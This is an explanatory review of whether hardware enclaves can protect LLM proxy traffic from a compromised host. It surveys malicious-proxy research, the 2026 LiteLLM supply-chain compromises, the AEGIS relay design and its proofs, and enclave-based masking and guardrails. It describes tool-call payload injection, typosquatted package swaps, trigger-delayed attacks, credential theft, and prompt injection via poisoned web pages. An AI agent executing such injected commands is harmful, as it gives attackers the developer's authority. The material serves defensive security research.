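# Whether enclave-protected inspection proxies can defend LLM traffic against a compromised host

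## What an LLM proxy sees and what a hardware enclave promises

A large language model (LLM) proxy is a service that forwards requests to a model provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Companies run one to give all their applications a single address and a single bill, to move traffic to another provider when one fails, and to keep the provider's API keys out of individual developers' hands. Some proxies, called inspection proxies, also read the traffic to find, block or mask passwords, personal data and malicious instructions. "Router", "gateway" and "relay" mean much the same thing as "proxy". The software is widely used. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that LiteLLM, the dominant open-source proxy, has been downloaded over 240 million times from one public registry of ready-to-run software images.

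A proxy runs on a host, which is a machine with its operating system and, in a cloud, a hypervisor (software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones). An attacker who controls the operating system or hypervisor has compromised the host and ordinarily gets access to everything the proxy has. A hardware enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is a region of a machine that the hardware isolates so that the host's software should not be able to read or change it. Putting the proxy in an enclave is therefore an obvious defense. How well it works depends on what the proxy holds, who is attacking, and how reliable the isolation is.

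### One request, there and back

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows what the host of an ordinary proxy can observe when a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing build. A coding agent is a program that lets a model read files and run commands on the developer's machine.

The developer has put the proxy's address into the agent's settings, along with a gateway credential that identifies the agent to the proxy. The agent builds a request from its standing instructions, the developer's prompt ("fix the failing build"), descriptions of the tools the model may call, and the files and command output it has collected so far. If one of those files contains a database password, so does the request. The agent then sends the request over a connection encrypted with TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. This connection ends at the proxy rather than the provider,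 so the proxy can decrypt the request.

The TLS connection ends at the proxy. The proxy decrypts the request, checks the gateway credential, picks one of its accounts with a provider, and replaces the credential with the provider key, which is that account's API key. It then re-encrypts the request and sends it to the provider over a separate TLS connection. The model responds with a tool call, such as an instruction to run `npm install lodash`, which fetches a common JavaScript library. The proxy decrypts the response, counts the tokens for billing, and re-encrypts it for the agent, which runs the command. The agent then sends the command's output back through the proxy to the model, and the cycle repeats.

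The whole exchange sits in the proxy's memory as plaintext for the length of every request. Anyone with administrator rights on the host can read that memory. They can also read the configuration that holds the provider keys, or copy the private key behind the proxy's TLS certificate. None of this requires breaking encryption, and stricter TLS would not help. Certificate pinning, where a client accepts only one particular certificate, confirms that the agent has reached the proxy it chose, but does not stop an administrator from reading that proxy's memory.

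The harm depends on what the attacker steals or alters. A stolen prompt discloses its contents. A stolen provider key works from anywhere until somebody revokes it, so the attacker can keep running up charges after the break-in ends. An altered tool call is probably the worst of the three, because the agent runs it with the developer's own authority. Changing one word in an install command can make the developer's machine run the attacker's package.

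(Why not encrypt from the agent all the way to the provider, and let the proxy carry sealed packets? Because then the proxy could neither inspect the traffic nor attach a provider key, and those were the reasons for having it.)

### What hostile proxies have done with this

*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, April 2026) is the first systematic measurement of proxies that abuse their position. The researchers bought access to 28 paid proxies from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026), they registered an account with each proxy and ran a sandboxed coding agent through it on realistic programming tasks. They executed every tool call that came back and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. A separate analysis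 agent then reviewed the suspicious runs and separated harmless rewriting from attacks.

Nine proxies, one paid and eight free, injected malicious code into tool calls. Seventeen, all free, used AWS credentials that the researchers had planted in the traffic as bait, and one drained a planted Ethereum wallet holding less than $50. The injection rate was 3.6% among paid proxies (one of 28) and 2% among free ones, but a single paid case is too few to tell which group is more likely to inject code.

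Liu and colleagues sort the behaviour into two core attacks and two refinements, and later work has taken over their labels:

- AC-1, payload injection. The proxy alters a tool call on its way back from the provider to the agent. The result is still valid for the tool in question, so nothing looks wrong to the agent.
- AC-1.a, dependency-targeted injection. The proxy changes only the name of a package in an install command, for instance `requests` to `reqeusts`, having registered the misspelt package beforehand. A filter that checks download domains lets this through, since the command still installs from the usual registry.
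- AC-1.b, conditional delivery. The proxy behaves honestly until a trigger fires. One proxy in the sample waited for 50 requests. Another attacked only sessions on Rust or Go projects in which the agent ran commands without asking the user.
- AC-2, secret exfiltration. The proxy changes nothing, scans the traffic for credentials and keeps what it finds.

AC-2 leaves no trace in the responses, so the researchers could detect it only when a thief used the bait. A proxy that only stored prompts would have appeared clean. AC-1.b can evade any test of fixed length. The counts are therefore minimums for the proxies in the sample.

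These figures are not estimates for proxies in general, though, because two open-source templates account for most of the free set, most of the sample comes from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the study leaves out enterprise deployments. The newer *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found fewer problems in a more respectable part of the market. It tested 20 services with public prices, English interfaces and ordinary card payment, and confirmed no injection in 3,332 responses to harmless coding and setup requests. Four services returned tool calls that the request had explicitly disabled, in the first round of tests but not in the second. The study did not test for misuse of credentials, and its stand-alone requests could have missed attacks that wait for a long agent session, so its result is compatible with the April one.

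An honest operator is not enough to protect traffic, either. Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys. Strangers ran 100 million tokens through it, and the contents of more than seven coding sessions became visible to whoever held the key. The team also set up badly secured decoy proxies, which other people incorporated into their relay chains. The decoys received 440 coding sessions containing 99 credentials, and in 401 of those sessions the agent was already running commands without confirmation. A client configures only the nearest proxy, but a request may pass through several more behind it, each with access to the full plaintext.

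Client-side defences are weak because the client never sees the original response. In synthetic tests, a strict allowlist of domains and packages blocked every plain injection with a 1% false-alarm rate, but it failed every time against an attacker who knew about it. Fu and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode with 400 handmade malicious injections. Without added protection, none of the agents stopped any of them. Allowlists and review by a second model helped in some settings but did not fully protect the agents in any.

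Liu and colleagues call for providers to sign their tool calls, which would let clients detect every form of AC-1. No major provider did so as of their study. Signatures would not prevent AC-2, because the secrets have already crossed the proxy by the time the provider signs anything. Xie and colleagues observe that all four attacks depend on plaintext access at the proxy, and that taking this access away from the host stops them all. They designed AEGIS, their enclave-based proxy, on that basis.

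### The LiteLLM compromises

The operators of the proxies in the April study were deliberately malicious or, at best, careless. An honest operator worries instead that an outsider will get in, as happened to LiteLLM's users twice in 2026.

On 24 March attackers uploaded two malicious versions of the LiteLLM package, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the index from which Python programmers install software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) provisionally traces the attack to a compromised copy of Trivy, a security scanner that ran in the project's build process. In both versions, the file that runs the proxy server contained code that collected environment variables (which often hold provider keys), SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, and sent them to a domain made to look like LiteLLM's own. LiteLLM and PyPI, which were in a position to know, both attribute the upload to stolen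 publishing credentials. Some other accounts, including Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, blame "dependency confusion", in which an installer fetches a package of the right name from the wrong source.

The project put the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is the better one because PyPI did the quarantining. It also estimates that 40–50% of all LiteLLM installs took the newest version. The official container image was unaffected because it fixed its dependencies to known versions. It is unclear how many organisations lost something. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) takes the number in its title from the security firm CloudSEK, which describes it as a reconstruction that needs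 independent verification.

The October compromise went deeper. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) describes it from inside the company. In May, someone committed a configuration file containing an internal tool's master key to a public repository. The team removed the file but never revoked the key. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation. The attacker used that token to steal others, looking especially for keys to model providers. On 21 October, they pointed the release system at a malicious repository, started a release under one engineer's identity and approved it under another's. Releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office, but LiteLLM had relaxed that rule that week.

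This time the container images were malicious too. The code stole AI provider keys and cloud credentials, according to Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026). In *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, Martin (2026) reports about 49,000 downloads and says the attacker tried to use stolen AWS credentials within four and a half hours of the upload. The attacker was checking which of Amazon's AI models each account could reach. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin wrote.

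Whether an enclave would have helped depends on where the malicious package was installed. If the package was elsewhere on the host, and the proxy and its keys were inside an enclave, the attacker's code could not have read the keys or the plaintext. If the operator had built the enclave's contents from the malicious release, the attacker's code would have run inside the enclave, with access to the plaintext.

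Ordinary bugs in the proxy raise the same problem, because an enclave does not correct faulty code running inside it. Crosley describes a LiteLLM flaw, fixed in August 2026, that let any user with a valid gateway credential redirect a request to a server of their choice, and the proxy then sent its provider key to that server.

### Enclave, measurement, attestation

On an ordinary computer, whoever controls a lower layer of software controls everything above it. An application can't read another application's memory, but the operating system can read both, and a hypervisor can read the operating system's memory. An ordinary proxy therefore can't protect itself from a compromised host, however carefully it was written.

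In an enclave, the hardware reserves a region of memory for one program or one virtual machine and blocks access by everything else, including software that would normally be allowed to read it. On Intel's and AMD's designs, the processor also encrypts this memory with keys that the host's software cannot obtain, so a copy of the raw contents is unreadable.

Isolation alone is of little use to a remote client, because the agent on the developer's laptop cannot verify whether it is connected to an enclave or what program the enclave is running. Two further mechanisms address this.

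A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the code that the platform loaded into the enclave, so changing even one byte of the code changes the measurement completely. The platform computes the measurement at load time, so the program can't supply a false one. An attestation is a statement of the running code's measurement, signed with an attestation key on the machine. A chain of certificates links that key to the hardware vendor. The client checks the signature and the chain, and compares the measurement with the value it expects. If these checks pass, the client knows that a genuine enclave somewhere is running exactly that code.

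It does not yet know that the code is any good. A measurement of a proxy that copies every prompt to a file is a perfectly valid measurement. For the number to mean anything, somebody must have read the source code and confirmed that it builds to that number. (Nor does the client know, from the signature alone, that the attested enclave is the party at the other end of its own connection.)

The trusted computing base is all the code and hardware that must behave correctly for a guarantee to hold. For a proxy in an enclave, it includes the proxy's own code, every library inside the enclave, the processor with its firmware, and the vendor's signing keys. People tend to forget that it also includes the client-side program that checks the attestation. A flaw in any one of these can undo the guarantee, so designers try to keep the list short.

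Xie and colleagues, following earlier theoretical work, make the promise precise by splitting it into three properties. Execution integrity means that the host cannot get anyone to accept an output that the loaded program would not have produced. Attestation unforgeability means that nobody without the platform's root key can produce a valid attestation for something no enclave ever ran. Memory confidentiality takes the form of a guessing game. The host names two possible secrets, $s_0$ and $s_1$. A hidden coin toss $\beta$ decides which of them the enclave works on. The host watches everything that a host can watch and then announces a guess $\beta'$. The property holds if the host's advantage

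$$\left|\Pr[\beta' = \beta] - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

is negligible, or in other words if all that watching was worth no more than a guess.

The game admits only pairs of secrets with the same leakage, $\mathcal{L}(s_0) = \mathcal{L}(s_1)$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is what the host may see anyway. For a proxy, this includes the length of the prompt and reply, their timing, and the number of tokens billed. A proxy can therefore satisfy the definition even if the host can tell a short prompt from a long one. More importantly, Xie and colleagues assume that the hardware has these properties rather than proving it, and their model excludes physical attacks and processor side channels (leaks through the hardware's timing and memory behaviour). Whether real chips satisfy the definitions is an empirical question.

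### SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Nitro Enclaves

Most of the discussion concerns four products, which differ in what they place inside the enclave and who the client relies on to confirm it is there.

| | What it isolates | What enforces the isolation | Who vouches for the attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of a single application | The Intel processor | Intel: a special enclave on the machine signs, and Intel certifies its key |
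| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | The Intel processor and a small module of Intel software | Intel, also through a signing enclave on the machine |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | The AMD processor and the firmware of its built-in security processor | AMD: the security processor signs, and AMD certifies its key |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A separate virtual machine carved out of a customer's own cloud server | Amazon's Nitro hypervisor and hardware | Amazon |

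SGX allows the smallest trusted computing base, because the operating system stays outside the enclave and a developer can in principle confine the enclave to the few functions that touch secrets. However, existing software seldom runs in an SGX enclave without adaptation. TDX and SEV-SNP instead create an enclave that holds an entire virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. An operator can move an existing proxy into one almost unchanged, but the client must then trust the guest operating system and everything installed on it.

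Nitro Enclaves, unlike SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, don't protect against the hypervisor. The customer rents an ordinary virtual server from Amazon and splits off some of its processor cores and memory into a second, sealed virtual machine. This enclave has no disk or network card of its own and can communicate only with the parent server, over a local channel. Root on the parent server gives no access to the enclave, but Amazon's hypervisor enforces that separation, and Amazon signs the attestation. Xie and colleagues give the usual definition of an enclave, which includes resistance to the hypervisor, but they built their prototype on Nitro, where the hypervisor is part of the trusted computing base.

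### Who might be attacking

"The host is compromised" covers people of very different means, so it helps to put them in order of power.

The attacker at the bottom has root, meaning unlimited administrator rights, on the proxy's server. This is the attacker for whom there is the most evidence. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026), from Microsoft, describes intruders exploiting LiteLLM gateways, harvesting credentials and installing cryptocurrency miners. All four enclave products are meant to stop such an attacker from reading the proxy's memory. With a confidential virtual machine, however, if the proxy and its operating system both run inside the enclave, an attacker who breaks into that operating system is inside the enclave too. The hardware then shields the attacker's activities from the host just as it shields the proxy. Nitro and SGX leave the everyday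 operating system outside the enclave, which makes it harder to expose the proxy this way by mistake.

The next attacker is the proxy's operator, who has root legitimately and also decides which code goes into the enclave, issues the gateway credentials, owns the provider accounts and keeps the logs. Isolation alone doesn't protect against a dishonest operator, who can load a malicious program into the enclave, or run no enclave and claim otherwise. Clients are protected only if they check the enclave's measurement and refuse to send anything when it is wrong. The hostile proxies that Liu and colleagues caught were run by operators of this kind.

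A cloud company that controls the hypervisor, or an intruder who has taken it over, can also pause the virtual machine at any instant, choose which physical memory it gets, and watch which parts of that memory it accesses. Intel and AMD designed SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with this attacker in mind. A customer of Nitro Enclaves relies on Amazon's internal controls instead.

A more powerful attacker than these is someone with physical access to the server: a data centre technician, a burglar, or the operator again, if the machine is in the operator's own building. They can attach equipment to the memory or the power supply. Memory encryption makes this somewhat harder, but the vendors' guarantees do not cover a determined attacker with such equipment.

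The hardware vendor is at the top of the chain of trust. It designs the processor, writes the firmware and controls the root key, so it could in principle sign an attestation for an enclave that does not exist. An enclave therefore cannot protect against its own vendor. With Nitro Enclaves, the hardware vendor is also the cloud provider.

The rungs are ordered by power, not frequency. The documented abuse of LLM proxies comes almost entirely from the lower two, stolen access and dishonest operators, and a proxy that dealt only with those would be worth having. The upper rungs matter most to a company that mainly fears its cloud provider or a government with power over that provider.

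Two gaps remain whichever attacker is assumed. One is on the client's machine, where the prompt starts in plaintext and an intruder can read it before it is encrypted. For example, Martin reports, citing Microsoft's analysis, that the October LiteLLM malware ran whenever Python started, whether or not the program used LiteLLM. A developer who had installed the package on a laptop would have lost secrets there, however well the proxy was protected.

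The other gap is that the host can always refuse service. It supplies the enclave with processor time and carries every packet, so it can cut the power, drop a connection or stall a reply halfway. As Xie and colleagues put it, a hostile host can make a request fail but cannot make the client accept a tampered response as successful. Failed requests can still weaken an inspection proxy's protection, because many applications fall back to another route when the usual one stops responding. If the fallback is an unprotected proxy or a direct connection that nobody inspects, a host that can't read the traffic can still push it onto a path without an enclave.

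## Choosing what runs inside the enclave

The builder has to hide only the proxy's handling of prompts and replies from the host. The enclave can hold a small relay that forwards bytes unchanged, with everything else left outside, or it can hold the code that an inspection proxy needs to parse, scan or rewrite the text.

Xie and colleagues argue that neither running the entire proxy in the enclave nor running only a side component there works. If the entire proxy runs inside, the measurement covers a large program that changes with every release, and clients can't realistically tie that measurement to source code that somebody has read. If only a side component runs inside, the host still decrypts the traffic, so every attack on plaintext still works, and the attestation, though accurate, doesn't cover the code that handles the plaintext. Their design, AEGIS, encloses the code that handles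 plaintext and as little else as possible.

### A relay that changes nothing

The AEGIS enclave terminates the client's encrypted session, relays the request and the response, and holds the list of addresses to which plaintext may be sent. The host handles authentication, scheduling, billing and management. It also stores the provider keys, so AEGIS hides the prompts from the host but not the keys. On the developer's machine, a small program called the sidecar checks the enclave's attestation before forwarding any of the agent's requests.

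The relay then handles each request as follows:

1. The enclave decrypts the request and separates the body (the prompt, the tool descriptions and any files) from the gateway credential.
2. It asks the host how to route this caller. The question holds the gateway credential, labels for the model, platform and session, and a list of accounts that have already failed on this request.
3. The host refuses, or replies with the names of a provider, an account and a policy, along with a provider key.
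4. The enclave looks up the policy name in a table inside its own measured image and finds the provider's address there. If the table has no such name, the request fails.
5. The enclave removes the gateway credential, adds the provider key, drops every header that is not on a fixed list, and sends the body to that address without changing a byte.
6. If the call fails, the enclave notes the failure and returns to step 2, up to a set number of attempts. It stops retrying once any part of a response has reached the client.
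7. It passes on each piece of the response as it arrives. It sends the end-of-stream marker only if the provider sent one, so the client can recognise a response that somebody cut short. Then it reports token counts, status and latency to the host for billing.

Apart from the encrypted packets that the host carries, this is all that passes between the two. The control channel has one call for routing and one for usage, with eighteen fields between them, and no field can hold a network address or any of the body. (The usage fields are plain numbers. A dishonest relay could still hide text in numbers, so this protection depends on the relay's code being the code that the client reviewed.)

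The address table limits where a compromised host can send requests. On an ordinary proxy, an attacker with root can replace a provider's configured address with that of the attacker's own server, and the proxy will send plaintext there over a valid TLS connection. In AEGIS, the host can only pick a name from the table. If a provider responds with a redirect, the enclave returns it to the client instead of following it. The prototype's table has three valid pairs of provider and policy, so the host has at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits of influence over where a request goes, and the client could review all three destinations in advance.

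AEGIS also keeps no state in the enclave between requests. This prevents rollback attacks, in which the host restores an older copy of a program's saved state, for instance to bring back a revoked permission.

### What the proofs assume

Xie and colleagues define security through four games that a malicious host tries to win:

- Confidentiality. This is the guessing game from the definition of memory confidentiality, now played with two request bodies that would look the same from outside.
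- Destination authority. The host wins if a plaintext body reaches an address outside the table.
- Faithful relay. The host wins if the provider receives, or the client accepts, anything other than what the other side sent.
- Streaming integrity. The host wins if the client takes a truncated response for a complete one.

For the first game they prove that the host's advantage over a coin toss has this upper bound:

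$$\mathsf{Adv}^{\text{conf}} \le \mathsf{Adv}^{\text{memory}} + \mathsf{Adv}^{\text{execution}} + \mathsf{Adv}^{\text{attestation}} + \mathsf{Adv}^{\text{client channel}} + \mathsf{Adv}^{\text{provider channel}}$$

The first three terms on the right measure how well an attacker can break the hardware's memory confidentiality, execution integrity and attestation unforgeability. The other two measure how well an attacker can break the encrypted connections on either side of the enclave. The proof changes the game step by step. It first rules out forged attestations, then rules out the enclave deviating from its program. Next it replaces what the host sees on each connection with something that reveals only lengths and timing, and finally it swaps the secret in the enclave's memory for a fixed one. Each change shifts the host's chance of guessing correctly by at most one of the five terms. After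 the last change, nothing the host sees depends on which body the client sent, so it guesses correctly exactly half the time.

The bounds for the other games have fewer terms. The bounds for faithful relay and streaming integrity depend on execution integrity and the two connections. The bound for destination authority depends only on execution integrity and the connection to the provider.

The confidentiality proof assumes that the program in the enclave is non-interfering, which means that everything the host can observe (error messages, log lines, outgoing headers, retries, the moment at which a buffer empties) depends only on information the host is allowed to have, such as the length of the body. This assumption matters most to somebody deciding what to put in the enclave, because it's the one their own code can break. Xie and colleagues have not proved it for AEGIS by machine, but they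 support it with tests and with the claim that the relay is short enough to read.

They did check the order of the protocol's steps with ProVerif, a tool that searches for attacks on an abstract model of a protocol in which the cryptography is perfect. ProVerif confirmed all five properties they tested, using ten queries. They then made six variants of the model, each missing one check, and some proofs failed in every variant. Without the address table, for example, the body was no longer secret.

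### Attack tests and running cost

Xie and colleagues tested all four attack classes from the study by Liu and colleagues. All four succeeded against a plain router, and AEGIS blocked them all. The host in AEGIS has no plaintext to rewrite or search, so a cleverer payload would not help an attacker. The tests therefore check that the implementation matches the design, rather than measuring a detection rate as tests of a malware scanner would.

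The more informative tests interfere with what the host still controls. When the host named a policy that was not in the table, the request failed. In another test, the host's records named a different model from the one in the client's request, and the enclave forwarded the client's version. The team also recorded the host's network traffic during a live streamed response and found only ciphertext. This test rejects an empty recording, which would otherwise pass. To check that the relay changes nothing, they sent it images, tool calls, odd encodings and oversized messages, and compared its output with the input.

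The speed tests used an Amazon server with two virtual processors assigned to the enclave, and a local stand-in that answered instantly in place of the provider. The median overhead for a small request was 5.7 ms. The same relay running as an ordinary program on the host took 3.7 ms, so the protected path accounts for 2 ms. Overhead stayed near 5.7 ms for requests up to about 10 KB, then grew with request size to 52 ms at 1 MB and 183 ms at 4 MB, because every byte must be encrypted and copied across the boundary. Opening a session adds a one-time 12 ms.

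A coding agent resends much of its accumulated context at each step, so its requests may well be larger than 10 KB, and the 5.7 ms figure is probably too low for that use. The added delay is still small compared with the time a model call takes. Median request times across three real providers ranged from 0.9 to 1.2 seconds. In 100 paired comparisons of streamed responses, AEGIS delayed the first token by a median of 19.5 ms, while the provider's own delay varied by hundreds of milliseconds.

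Xie and colleagues exclude physical attacks and processor side channels, and they assume that the provider and the model are honest. A certificate authority could defeat the address table by issuing a false certificate for a provider's address, since the enclave accepts any valid certificate for the right name. The host still chooses the account and could roll back its own billing records. The host also performs the enclave's networking, so nothing underneath the relay would stop it from connecting elsewhere if it were faulty. The traffic sizes and timing that the host sees can also reveal some of the text.

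The assumption about the provider and the model is the most awkward one for a company that wants inspection. If a model reads a poisoned web page and responds with a harmful command, AEGIS delivers the command unchanged. It also delivers any database password in a developer's file to the provider.

### Masking personal data inside the enclave

*Portcullis* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses what the provider learns from prompts, which AEGIS does not. Portcullis runs in an Intel TDX confidential virtual machine and replaces personal data in prompts with placeholders before they leave. Given "my name is Alice, my email is Alice@xx.com", it sends the model "my name is `<Name_1>`, my email is `<Email_1>`". It stores each placeholder with its original value in a database in the machine's encrypted memory, and when the model's reply contains `<Name_1>`, it puts "Alice" back.

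Finding the personal data is the hard part. Portcullis chains four detectors: fixed text patterns, a recogniser built on the company's own database of users, Microsoft's open-source tool Presidio, and BERT-NER, a neural network that picks out names and places. Where possible, the slow detectors run ahead of time in the background and save what they find in a counting Bloom filter, a compact structure for quickly checking whether a name has come up before.

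This makes masking fast. In tests with a small Llama model, masking took 33.8 ms in the enclave and 31.9 ms outside it, and restoring took 2.8 ms and 2.2 ms. The model took 2,744 ms, so the two steps in the enclave added 1.3%. Hide-and-Seek, an earlier masking system, took about 3.5 seconds for the same two steps. Startup is slower in the enclave, where an instance takes tens of seconds, compared with less than 20 for a similar one outside.

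Zhan and colleagues tested the accuracy of each detector by itself on a public collection of texts with labelled personal data and on the Enron emails, a large archive from a bankrupt energy company.

| Detector | Missed, labelled texts | Exact match, labelled texts | Missed, Enron | Exact match, Enron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns | 79% | 14% | 31% | 14% |
| Company's own recogniser | 63% | 26% | 0.9% | 99% |
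| Presidio | 27% | 65% | 4% | 7% |
| BERT-NER | 11% | 82% | 2% | 5% |

The company's own recogniser was almost perfect on the Enron emails, where a database listed the names to look for, but did badly without such a list. BERT-NER did best on unfamiliar text but still missed 11% of the personal data. The speed test ran all four detectors together, while the accuracy test ran them one at a time, so the full chain's miss rate is unknown, though it should be lower than any single detector's. Neither dataset tests for passwords and API keys in source files, which are the most important things for a coding proxy to catch.

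Masking also changes the model's answers. Zhan and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini's replies to masked and unmasked prompts and found an average similarity of about 0.75 on the labelled texts, where 1 means the same words in the same proportions. This measure counts shared words, so it doesn't distinguish a harmless rephrasing from a wrong answer. Xie and colleagues reject masking for coding agents because rewriting would break tool calls. That objection seems too strong when the model merely repeats a placeholder, since Portcullis restores the original value, but it is right when the model has to work with the value itself. For example, a model that sees only `<Email_1>` cannot check the address for typing errors.

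### A whole gateway inside the enclave

OpenGradient, which runs a blockchain-based network for model calls, puts much more into its Nitro enclave. A request first passes a payment check. LangChain, a widely used library for calling models, then converts it into the format of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI or another provider. The gateway works out the price from the tokens used, signs the response and sends it back. It parses and rebuilds every request, as an inspection proxy would, but does not scan for secrets or attacks.

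Using the same method, Xie and colleagues counted 10,434 lines of source code in this gateway and 1,236 in AEGIS. Some of the extra code implements features that AEGIS lacks, including signed receipts that a client can check later and an optional intermediary that hides the client's network address from the enclave. The counts also appear to cover only each project's own code. According to OpenGradient's developer instructions, the file listing its library versions is part of the enclave image and affects the measurement. A client who relies on that measurement therefore also relies on LangChain and the other libraries.

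*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) describes a design between these two, in which administration stays on the host but the enclave parses requests and builds the calls to providers. Whatever code sees the plaintext must also apply the routing policy, because otherwise the host could change the meaning of a request before or after the protected step. Each client sends a contract that lists the permitted providers and models, the order in which to try them, the failures that allow a switch, and the prices. The operator has its own signed policy, and the enclave does only what both permit. If the contract puts provider A first and allows provider B only after a timeout at A, going straight to B is a violation even though B is on the list.

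AEGIS offers no such control, since its host may choose any entry in the table. The extra checking has low overhead in software. On a single Apple computer, without an enclave, it added 0.44 ms at the 95th percentile and cut peak throughput by about a fifth. The evidence from a real enclave is limited to 30 live requests through Nitro, which all succeeded but used a single route.

Their contracts reach the enclave as signed messages after it has started, so routes and prices can change without changing the measurement. An inspection proxy could receive its detection rules the same way. Clients wouldn't have to approve a new measurement for every new rule, but they would have to decide whose signature on the rules to accept, since a bad rule can do as much harm as bad code.

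### What inspection costs

The most obvious cost is code that reads hostile input. A coding agent's requests include web pages, bug reports and files from other people's projects, any of which an attacker may have written. A relay can treat all this as opaque bytes. A scanner has to decode it, and a memory error in the decoder could give the attacker control of a program that holds everybody's plaintext. (AEGIS does not avoid parsing altogether, since it must find the token counts in each response.)

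An enclave does not protect against flaws in its own code, and a confidential virtual machine contains a lot of code, including a full operating system and network services, as *RealmEye* (2026) observes of Arm's version. Portcullis runs a Linux guest, a container system, a database and several language-processing tools inside its boundary. Zhan and colleagues call its operation leak-proof because Bandit, a program that searches Python code for known kinds of mistakes, reported no issues. This is weak evidence, since Bandit does not examine the operating system or the database. Zhan and colleagues also concede that no tool can rule out a breach.

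The guarantee is also harder to state when a proxy rewrites traffic, because the client knows which program made the changes but not whether they were right. With a relay, knowing that the reviewed code is running is enough to know that nobody changed the bytes. Signatures alone do not prove that a proxy's changes were right. In OpenGradient's *Private LLM Inference*, the request hash covers the request as the gateway received it, before LangChain converts it. According to the paper, a matching hash proves to clients that the model answered their exact prompt, but this is true only if the conversion is faithful.

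More detailed receipts narrow this gap. Phala's *Private AI Gateway* (2026) describes an enclave gateway that can record separate hashes of the client's request, the version its middleware passed on, the version it sent to the provider, the provider's response and the final response. *AEX* (2026) proposes a chain of signed receipts, one for each trusted intermediary that alters a request, linking the hash before the change to the hash after it. A client can then see that a change occurred and who made it. Wang and Tian go further by having the client repeat the conversion and compare the results. This works for a predictable change of format, but it would not work for a masking step like Portcullis's, which depends on a private list of users that the client doesn't have.

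Proof that a scanner ran does not show that the scanner works well. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, put a safety filter around an AI agent in a Nitro enclave and gave users a signed proof that the filter had processed each response. Verification failed every time they altered the filter's code, the attestation or the response. However, the filter, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe messages in their test. Users can check the proof only if the filter's code is public, whereas an ordinary inspection proxy can keep its rules secret. Publishing the code also lets an attacker test messages against the filter in private until one gets through.

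In their setup, filtering and generating responses took 25–38% longer with the enclave than without it, and the server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one. AEGIS added far less delay on the same kind of enclave, so most of the slowdown probably comes from how they built and connected the agent. Their timings also varied widely between requests.

### Verdicts and logs

Unlike a relay, a scanner produces a judgment about the prompt. An attacker on the host could use an alert that a request contained a password to identify which session to target. If the enclave sends such alerts to the host's ordinary logging system, the program is no longer non-interfering in the sense of the AEGIS proof, and the confidentiality bound does not apply. The builder would have to add the verdict to the list of information that may be revealed to the host, then decide whether that is acceptable.

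Even if the enclave does not report what it did with a request, the host can infer some of it from the packets it carries. It can notice when a request enters the enclave and no call to a provider follows. It can also detect masking by comparing the length of what goes in with the length of what comes out, since `<Email_1>` is shorter than `Alice@xx.com`.

Security staff will want a record of what the scanner found, and the safe way to provide one is to encrypt it for a reader whose key the host does not hold. Publishing hashes instead of the text can still reveal a prompt. Wang and Tian point out that anyone who suspects a prompt was one of two candidates can hash both and see which one matches. OpenGradient's *Verifiable LLM Execution* lists three settings for what its network records on a blockchain: nothing, batches built from hashes of prompts and answers (the default), or the complete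 prompt and answer. An enclave cannot keep prompts and answers confidential under the third setting, and the default may not adequately protect prompts that are easy to guess.

The text can also leak on its way to the scanner. Jin and colleagues called Llama Guard through OpenRouter, a commercial LLM proxy, instead of running it in their enclave, so another company's proxy received the text the filter was meant to check. A scanner that is itself a language model can instead run on a graphics processor with its own enclave support. In *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), Hazy Research, a Stanford laboratory, found that this added less than 1% to the latency of a 32-billion-parameter model on inputs of about 8,000 tokens. Their system was an unaudited prototype for measuring speed. A proxy built this way would add the graphics processor and its firmware to the trusted computing base.

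### Containing the scanner

A builder who needs inspection can limit the damage by subdividing the enclave. *Tyche* (2025) describes a system that creates isolated compartments inside a confidential virtual machine. In its main example, an outer compartment decrypts prompts and passes them to an inner one, which runs the model software. The inner compartment can reach the outside only through the outer one, which encrypts everything that leaves, so the model software cannot leak a prompt even if it is malicious. *TrustMee* (2026) similarly confines the code that checks attestations in a software sandbox that limits its access to files, the network and computing time.

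The same layout would suit an inspection proxy, although neither work tests it on one. A relay like that of AEGIS would hold the keys and the connections. The scanner would sit in the inner compartment, receive a copy of each request, and return only "allow" or "refuse". The relay would send allowed requests to the provider unchanged, so an attacker who took over the scanner could allow a bad request or block a good one, but could not alter a tool call or send a prompt to another address.

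Replies need more care because an agent may act on the first part of a streamed tool call before the rest arrives. The relay would have to hold each tool call until it was complete and the scanner had approved it, which would reduce the speed benefit of streaming.

Masking does not fit this layout because its purpose is to change the text. The compartment can still stop the masking code from opening its own connections, but the relay must send whatever text that code returns. A company that only wants to stop dangerous requests can therefore keep most of AEGIS's guarantees, but to hide personal data from the provider, it has to trust the masking code with the content of every prompt.

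## Checking which code is running before sending a prompt

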